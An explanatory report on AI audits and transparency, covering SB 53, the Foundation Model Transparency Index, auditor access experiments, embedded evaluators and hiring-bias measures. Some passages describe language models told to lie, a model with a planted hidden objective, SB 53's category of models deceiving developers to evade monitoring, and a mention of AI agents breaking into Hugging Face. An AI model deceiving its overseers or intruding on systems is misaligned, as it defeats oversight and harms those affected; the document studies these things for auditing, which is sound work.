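A public register would solve part of the null compliance problem, because outsiders would at least know who uses which system. Some governments keep registers of their own systems. In the United States, an executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI, except classified and sensitive ones. In the UK, public bodies publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government made mandatory for its departments in 2024. Each record has a short plain-language summary and a longer section on matters such as the system's data, its role in decisions and its risks.

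These registers depend on agencies reporting their own systems. New York City publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools. City & State (2026) covered a report in which the State Comptroller criticised the city for relying on its agencies to declare what they use. A city spokesperson told the publication that the March edition of the list documented a record number of tools.

People also learn much less from a register entry than from an audit. They might learn that a welfare agency uses a fraud detector, but not how often it flags innocent claimants. Registers still help outside auditors, who can't examine a system they don't know exists.

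### How much AI developers disclose

Many deployed systems are built on another company's model, so the auditee may not know how the most important component was made. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the developers of these models disclose. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies against 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and any outside tests; and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies reported on their own practices. The researchers gathered the information on the other six with help from AI agents, whose findings they checked by hand.

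The average score was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and three others were in the middle, averaging 36.

The fall from 58 overstates the decline in transparency, because the researchers had rewritten the indicators and added new companies. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

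Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Without information about the training data, an auditor who finds that a hiring tool treats a group badly may be unable to tell whether that group was missing from the data. Most companies published test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Overlap matters because a model can do well on questions it has seen without being able to answer new ones.

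A high score shows openness but does not directly measure whether a model is safe or fair. It also partly reflects effort, since companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest "frontier" models to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model or a substantially modified one (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report gives the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

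This is much less than an audit card would contain. A developer has to say how far outsiders were involved, but not what access they had or who paid them. It also doesn't have to report results by group. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so the definition would not cover a chatbot that gave worse financial advice to women.

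Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises only four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
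- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would therefore have to report it under the first category only if someone was hurt. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Only the fourth category clearly covers a near miss.

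The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will not see them. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, starting in January 2027. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the law as a way to build an evidence base for future regulation without halting the technology's development. Because the law defines an incident so narrowly, it may produce little evidence, and a first summary with no incidents would not show that nothing went wrong.

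### What to withhold

There are good reasons to keep some details private. If auditors publish a working attack before anyone has fixed the weakness, other people can use it. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and auditors need to keep their test questions from developers.

A company that chooses what to reveal can make a mediocre result look good, even if the tests were rigorous. Publishing audits also lets outsiders help regulators find them. The 32 companies that New York City reviewed came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, who had found the audits online. Without public posting, the city would have had fewer audits to review, and the Comptroller would have had less to check the city's work against.

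Much of what current reports omit would be of little use to an attacker. The lowest scores in *Audit Cards* were for access and integrity, but knowing that auditors had three weeks of black-box access and that the developer paid them doesn't help anyone break into a system. Error rates for men and women are similarly harmless. A report can even describe how serious an unfixed weakness is without giving the steps needed to exploit it.

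Trade secrets are harder to handle because a reader can't tell whether a missing passage contained a valuable method or an embarrassing result. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full text for five years. They must also describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, which gives readers much more information than an unexplained gap would.

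The usual compromise is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary, a regulator gets more detail, and the most sensitive material stays with the auditee and its auditors. An agency with a secret system can do something similar by releasing an unclassified summary. Under SB 53, the public gets the transparency report. The Office of Emergency Services also receives confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from large developers' internal use of their models. The unredacted documents stay with the developer.

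Tiered disclosure works only if the people who see the restricted material can and will examine it properly. New York's department missed most of the potential problems in audits that anyone could read. If employers had filed those audits confidentially, the outside researchers could not have checked them. This is a strong reason to keep dates, access, payment and results by group in the public tier, and to restrict only details that would help an attacker or reveal a real trade secret.

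## How much access does an auditor need?

Auditors usually want to see more than a system's inputs and outputs, but companies usually want to limit what they see. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that the value of access to the model depends on the type of audit, though both sides tend to assume that it determines how good an audit can be. Extra data helped more than access when measuring a gap between two groups, while access made most of the difference in catching a company that returns false answers.

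### Why auditors ask for more than inputs and outputs

Casper and colleagues made the first full case for giving auditors more than black-box access in 2024. An AI system has too many possible inputs to test, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a rare failure. Black-box auditors also can't test the model separately from its filters, and a company that knows the tests can prepare for them.

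White-box auditors have better ways to search for flaws. With an image classifier, they can compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, and use them to find images the classifier gets wrong. A black-box tester can only estimate the gradients, which takes many queries. White-box auditors can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

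Internal access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to each user's politics. A black-box auditor could read a thousand conversations without finding an example, but the next one might contain it. A white-box auditor could train a classifier to predict users' politics from the model's internal computations. If the classifier can't tell conservatives from liberals, the chatbot is unlikely to treat them differently. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and still in development.

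"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues for giving auditors "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the company's data and documents. An auditor who has seen the company's own test results can focus on what the company did not test.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but also describes its advantages. A black-box audit works on any model, and its results show how the system would behave. An auditor who studies only a model's internals still has to work out what they mean for the people who use the system.

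### What companies fear

Companies worry about trade secrets, the privacy of people in their data, and copying of their models. Copying is a worry even with black-box access. Goyal and colleagues cite researchers who used ordinary queries to work out characteristics of a model, extract text from its training data, or train a new model on its answers.

Deeper access increases the risk that sensitive information will leak. Charnock and colleagues note that an auditor who sees a model's output probabilities may be able to infer its size and design. An auditor who tests a model with its safeguards switched off learns things that would help an attacker, and one who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, so employees may leak more know-how than auditors do.

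Auditors are also targets for attackers. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents at METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

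One of the weaker objections to source code access is Google's claim, made while lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who report the claim, call it unsubstantiated.

### How Goyal, Cen and Ho compared access with data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors with different resources and measured how well each one did. Each simulated auditor was a "probe", a small neural network trained to do one audit task. The probe is a function h that takes S, everything the auditor can collect about the system, and estimates ψ, the fact the auditor wants to know. Training adjusts h to bring h(S) as close as possible to ψ.

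The researchers then varied three resources: model access, data and computing power. The lowest level of model access provided only the system's final answer. The next level added a score or probabilities, and further levels added the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. Data was the number of queries or conversations available to the probe. Computing power was the probe's size, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it).

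| | Fairness gaps | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Least access | Prediction | Prediction | Text of the reply |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
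| Measure of success | Average error in the estimated gap | AUROC | AUROC |

For each combination of resources, the researchers trained probes and tested them on cases left out of the training. They repeated this 64 times with different random choices, since a single run could do well by chance. They then drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good results, like contour lines on a map.

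These curves show when one resource can replace another. Suppose 300 queries with scores and 3,000 without scores both produce an average error of 0.05. The two combinations lie on the same curve, so an auditor who can't get the scores could ask for ten times as many queries. If the curve instead ran parallel to the data axis, extra queries would not help, and the auditor would have to insist on the scores.

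### Fairness gaps: data mattered more than access

In the first task, the probe estimated the demographic parity gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding a gap in some and penalising it in others so that the true gaps varied widely. They used 1,155 classifiers to train the probe and kept 253 for the final test.

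More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. An error of 0.08 means, for example, that an auditor estimated a gap of 12 percentage points when the true gap was 20. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters.

The researchers explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so a black-box auditor already has the right kind of information and mainly needs more of it. More data reduces sampling error. If a tool selects about half of each group and an auditor checks 50 people per group, the measured difference in selection rates will typically be off by about 10 percentage points by chance. With 5,000 people per group, the typical error falls to 1 point.

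For an audit like those in New York City, complete records are probably more useful than access to the hiring tool's internals. Many of those audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and the model's weights would not have provided that information.

### Substituted answers: access was decisive

In the second task, the probe had to detect when a dishonest auditee had substituted the answer to a different input. For example, an auditor might submit a loan application that the bank's program would refuse, and the bank might send back the program's answer to a very similar application that it would approve. To make the substitutes hard to detect, the researchers always chose the closest input that had the opposite prediction and a similar level of confidence.

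A probe with access only to predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or number of queries. This makes sense because the answer "approved" looks the same whichever application produced it. Access to the raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, perhaps because it is closest to the input and retains information that later layers lose. These gains brought the average to roughly 0.69, so even the probes with the most access made many mistakes.

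More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, mostly when the probe also had access to internal values. Making the probe larger rarely helped beyond the smallest sizes.

The experiment assumed the cheating company would hand over the real internal values for the substituted input. A more determined company might fake those too. Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder than changing a single answer, but they did not test it. A black-box auditor might also have options the probe lacked, such as comparing the bank's answers with decisions real customers received.

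### Lies: one layer gave most of the benefit

The third task used real language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a collection of replies labelled as honest or lies. A user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions.

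The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. A company that refused internal access but offered thirty times as much data would therefore have left the auditor slightly worse off. With 3,000 transcripts and access to one layer, the AUROC reached 0.98.

The layer closest to the output was the most useful, adding 0.13 on average. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less, so an auditor could get nearly all the benefit without seeing the whole model. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

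Results for individual models differ from the averages. With only the text of the replies, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for missing hidden layers. A regulator who based an access rule on tests of Gemma could easily require too little access for Mistral.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, the user stated a harmful purpose and the model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. On these lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing.

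Training on more transcripts usually lowered the scores on new kinds of lie slightly, and access to hidden layers also lowered them for some kinds. The researchers suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise when a model had been told to deceive, which would not help detect lies that arose in other ways. An auditor who reported an AUROC of 0.99 without testing other kinds of lie would give a very misleading impression of the detector.

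### How far the results apply

Two of the three tasks used small classifiers with five numerical inputs, trained on synthetic data, so a commercial hiring tool might behave differently. The third task used large models, but it covered only one audit question and took its conversations from a benchmark.

The researchers also knew the true answers, which they needed to train the probes. Someone auditing a real lending program doesn't have a thousand similar programs with known gaps to train them on. Goyal and colleagues therefore intend the method for researchers in a controlled setting, who can look for general patterns that auditors might use. The curves also show only what these probes achieved, and a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

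None of the probes used training data, documentation or the ability to retrain the model, all of which are central to Casper and colleagues' argument. The people running the probes also had an easier job than many auditors because they knew what they were looking for.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), cited by Goyal and colleagues, describes an auditing game that comes closer to the harder problem. Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams investigate a language model with a planted objective. A team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, but the team that could only query the model did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, though it doesn't show how much the weights and the data each helped, because the successful team had both. The teams' skill may also have mattered.

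Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together, for each type of audit. This would give auditors and companies more to negotiate over. For a fairness audit, a company that won't reveal its lending model's internals could instead offer far more of the model's decisions, and the auditor would lose little by accepting. An auditor who suspected the company of substituting answers would lose too much by accepting the same offer.

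Auditors also often get little time. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access and substantial information for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the results.

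### Secure access

Companies can give auditors deep access without giving them a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors remotely run any analysis they like while the weights stay on the company's servers. This is difficult to build because someone could reconstruct the weights by combining results that look harmless on their own.

In another arrangement, auditors write their tests using a mock version of the model and data, then submit the tests to run on the real ones. This protects the company well, but the auditors need a way to confirm that the results came from the real model.

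Auditors can also work on the company's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site work is expensive, but it gives auditors more freedom than remote access and makes it harder to take a model off the premises. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, rooms for reading documents, and logs of every file an auditor opens. Because these precautions take up staff time, they recommend a dedicated liaison at the company.

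For the most sensitive material, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests on-site access for only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also suggests that an AI system could summarise documents too sensitive to share. The auditors would then have to make sure the summary left out nothing important.

Auditors need their own precautions to protect confidential information. METR (2026) described its confidentiality rules in February, before the two security incidents. It sorts information into six levels of secrecy and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions, because even confirming that METR does not have access to a model can reveal something.

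### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators have the most access so far. They are outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced one such arrangement on 18 September. Evaluators from Accenture, a consultancy, would be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about their release and talk to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

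Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself will pay Accenture, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

A second arrangement followed on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

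METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger of AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were not specific enough. In an updated review, METR noted that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work with the company. A reader with only the public report would have found it harder to judge the argument.

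Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can, however, require METR to redact some of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

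Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that outside scientists may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, others can check their reasoning, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

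Embedded evaluation also requires the company's consent. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. A company that chooses its evaluators can give one unusually deep access and refuse another altogether. Goyal and colleagues describe the broader choice as between a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal and many outside auditors who see less but are more independent.

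A UK House of Commons committee has since sought the same access as METR. On 27 November, it asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December on commercial grounds, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work (White, 2026). The committee's chair replied the same day that a reason to withhold information from the public does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential (Byrne, 2026). He asked for the unredacted report in confidence by 11 December.

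## How is bias measured from a system's past decisions?

An auditor can use a system's records to compare how it treated different groups of people. The records must show each person's group and the decision, and some measures also require what happened afterwards, such as whether a borrower repaid the loan. The choice of measure matters because a system can pass one and fail another on the same records.

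### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Three of the usual measures need only the decisions:

- Selection rate = people selected from a group ÷ applicants from that group
- Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group
- Demographic parity gap = one group's selection rate − another group's selection rate

If a tool recommends 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants, the selection rates are 30% and 50%, the impact ratio is 0.60 and the gap is 20 percentage points.

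The ratio and the gap can rank tools differently. A tool that selects 2% of one group and 4% of another has a gap of 2 points but a ratio of 0.50. A tool that selects 80% and 98% has a gap of 18 points and a ratio of 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule even though the tool rejects people from the first group ten times as often.

The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the text published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference may still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if there were few applicants, or if a recruitment drive had brought in an unusual pool. An employer can also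 defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by showing that it predicts job performance.

The legal standing of the guidelines is now in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination. According to the department's summary, people who sue must show that a specific practice directly caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative that would make outcomes less unequal. The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that final action is projected for November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

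Even if the guidelines are withdrawn, employers can still be liable for neutral policies with unequal effects, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out. New York City's Local Law 144 also requires impact ratios. Auditors so have reason to keep calculating the ratio, but they should be careful when describing its legal significance.

### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates don't show whether the decisions were right. An auditor who knows how people turned out can use measures that do. Suppose "suitable" means that a person would do the job well:

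| Measure | Formula, worked out for each group |
|---|---|
| False positive rate | Unsuitable people recommended ÷ all unsuitable people |
| False negative rate | Suitable people rejected ÷ all suitable people |
| Calibration | Suitable people with a given score ÷ all people with that score |

A tool has equal error rates if its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same for every group. It is calibrated across groups if people with the same score are equally likely to be suitable, whatever their group. The error that hurts the person being scored is usually a false negative in hiring, but it was a false positive in the COMPAS dispute over predictions of reoffending.

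These measures are hard to use on real hiring records because an employer learns how well its recruits perform but never learns how the people it turned away would have performed. A bank has the same problem with the loans it refused. This is one reason audits of hiring tools rely heavily on selection rates.

The recorded outcomes may also be biased. If managers underrate older workers, a tool that copies the managers' ratings will look accurate. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues that used data on age discrimination in hiring. After they equalised the share of positive outcomes across groups, their classifiers appeared unbiased on the usual measures. When they corrected the biased labels in the test data, a 10% disparity remained, and in some conditions the measured discrimination reversed direction.

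*Fairness Is Not Enough* also warns that a tool can look neutral because it is incompetent. A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would have an impact ratio close to 1 and equal error rates. An auditor who reported only those figures would give a useless tool a good rating.

### Why equal error rates and calibration conflict

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the characteristic the tool is meant to predict. In 2016 and 2017, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, showed that when base rates differ between groups, a tool generally cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates across those groups.

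Take a tool with two possible outputs, "recommend" and "reject", and two groups of 100 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable applicants recommended | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable applicants recommended | 10 | 4 |
| Share of recommended applicants who are suitable | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

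A recommendation is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses suitable people equally often, but the false positive rates differ. To raise group B's rate to 20%, the tool would have to recommend 16 of its 80 unsuitable applicants. It would then recommend 32 people from group B, only half of them suitable, so an employer would have reason to trust recommendations for that group less.

Chouldechova's formula shows that changing the numbers would not help. Let p be a group's base rate and v the share of recommended applicants who are suitable. Then:

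false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

To see why, consider a group of n people, of whom pn are suitable. The tool recommends pn × (1 − false negative rate) of the suitable people. A fraction v of everyone it recommends is suitable, so multiplying the number of suitable people recommended by (1 − v)/v gives the number of unsuitable people recommended. Dividing that by the n(1 − p) unsuitable people in the group gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same v and false negative rate but different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never recommends an unsuitable person or never recommends a suitable one.

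Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for tools that give scores. Suppose the scores are true probabilities, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are suitable. The scores in a group then add up to the number of suitable people in it. If suitable people have an average score of y and unsuitable people an average score of x, this means that py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to:

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

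Treating both groups alike would require x and y to be the same in each. But the equation can hold for two different values of p only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the tool predicts perfectly.

Measures of bias can conflict when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of suitable people, so a company that chooses its own measure can often find one it passes. This conflict depends on the difference in base rates being real. If group B appears to have fewer suitable people only because managers rated them unfairly, the calculation matches the records but not the group's true share of suitable people.

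### Small samples and missing records

A difference between groups can arise by chance. The usual check is a z-test, which divides the difference in selection rates by the amount of variation that chance would normally produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. If the tool treated the groups alike, chance would produce a difference that large in either direction about 5% of the time.

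If a tool selects 50 of 100 people from one group and 30 of 100 from another, the impact ratio is 0.60 and z is 2.9. With 5 of 10 and 3 of 10, the ratio is still 0.60 but z is only 0.9, which is weak evidence of a real difference. In very large samples, even a small difference can be statistically significant. With 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,800 of 10,000, z is 2.8, but the ratio is 0.96, which looks harmless. For this reason, auditors often require both a low ratio and a significant difference.

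Testing many jobs produces more false alarms. An auditor who tested 1,000 perfectly fair jobs would expect about 50 to cross the 1.96 threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction ranks the results from strongest to weakest and requires stronger evidence than the ordinary threshold. It is designed to keep false alarms to an average of no more than 5% of the jobs flagged.

Auditors also need to know which group each applicant belongs to, and many applicants don't say. Including them could change the result in either direction, as it could in the New York City audits. An employer can't necessarily protect itself by keeping no records, because EEOC guidelines allow agencies to infer adverse impact from missing data if the group is underrepresented in that type of job.

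When numbers are too small, the guidelines also allow agencies to consider results from a longer period, or from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. Combining data this way is sensible if the circumstances are similar, but otherwise it can hide the bias the auditor is looking for.

### How pooled figures can hide a biased job

Suppose one vendor's tool screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each:

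| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black applicants' rate ÷ white applicants' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 90 of 200 (45%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.90 |

The pooled ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule, but the finance job alone has a ratio of 0.60 and fails. White applicants have the lower selection rate in the warehouse job, but their impact ratio is 50/60, or 0.83, so that job passes. The higher selection rate for Black applicants in the warehouse job does not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

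Pooling jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose a system accepts 80% of applicants from each group for one job and 20% from each group for another. If 20 Black applicants apply for the first job and 80 for the second, 32 are accepted. If 80 white applicants apply for the first and 20 for the second, 68 are accepted. The pooled Black acceptance rate is 0.47 times the white rate, although the two groups' rates are identical within each job. An auditor should therefore calculate the figures for each job before combining them.

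### Four million applications screened by one vendor

Pooling mattered in the largest study so far of a hiring tool in use. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games, processed all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block or change the findings.

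Applicants play 12 or 16 pymetrics games intended to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and Bommasani and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, following pymetrics' advice. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Because each position attracted about 2,400 applications, employers were unlikely to look at those applicants.

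The pooled selection rates were 58.3% for white applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was about 0.90, as in the example above. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier done a similar pooled analysis and also found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny.

The results for individual positions were different:

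| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the highest rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 26% and 15% are shares of applications, although two summaries of the research, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) and Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*, describe them as shares of applicants.

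Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so the 10.62% refers to 82 of 772 positions. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Without the correction, the number rises to 136. They found much less adverse impact against Hispanic applicants (six positions) and white applicants (four).

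Grouping positions by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. The average ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it did so for both Black and Asian applicants. There was little adverse impact by sex alone, but 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of this increase may come from the method, since comparing each group with the best of a larger number of groups tends to lower the ratios.

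About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to guess the missing races. They expect that their totals are too low, because they could not count these applicants or examine positions with too few applicants whose race was known. That expectation is reasonable for the totals, but the people who gave their race may differ from those who didn't, so the ratio for any particular position could be too high or too low.

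The study is directly relevant to Local Law 144 audits because the auditor in New York City's official example appears to merge a vendor's data across employers and positions. An auditor who followed that example could publish a reassuring ratio for a tool that failed the four-fifths rule in many of the jobs it screened for.

### Systemic rejection

The researchers also looked for "systemic rejection", which happens when the tools reject a person for every position they apply to. They suspected it would be more common when many employers use the same vendor.

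Some people will be rejected everywhere by bad luck, so the researchers needed a baseline. They asked how often it would happen if the decisions were independent. If positions recommend shares s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_k of their applicants, the chance of k rejections is:

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

For example, if three positions reject 40%, 50% and 50% of applicants, independent decisions would leave 10% of people with no recommendation. This baseline is the chance that three different people picked at random, one for each position, would all be rejected.

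Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants and the rejections were independent, the figure would be about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a baseline from each position's actual rejection rate and found more systemic rejection than that baseline at every number of applications they examined. Among people who applied to ten positions, the rate was 4%. This much-discussed figure represents only about 21 people, because just 522 made exactly ten applications. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it covers more than 35,000 people. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

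One cause is that at least 42 models served more than one employer, so an applicant to two employers that shared a model could get the same score twice, though few people in the data applied to two such employers. More often, the models were different but used the same record of how the applicant had played the games, which pymetrics kept for 330 days. If several models give similar weight to the same traits, one session of games can count against an applicant for that whole period.

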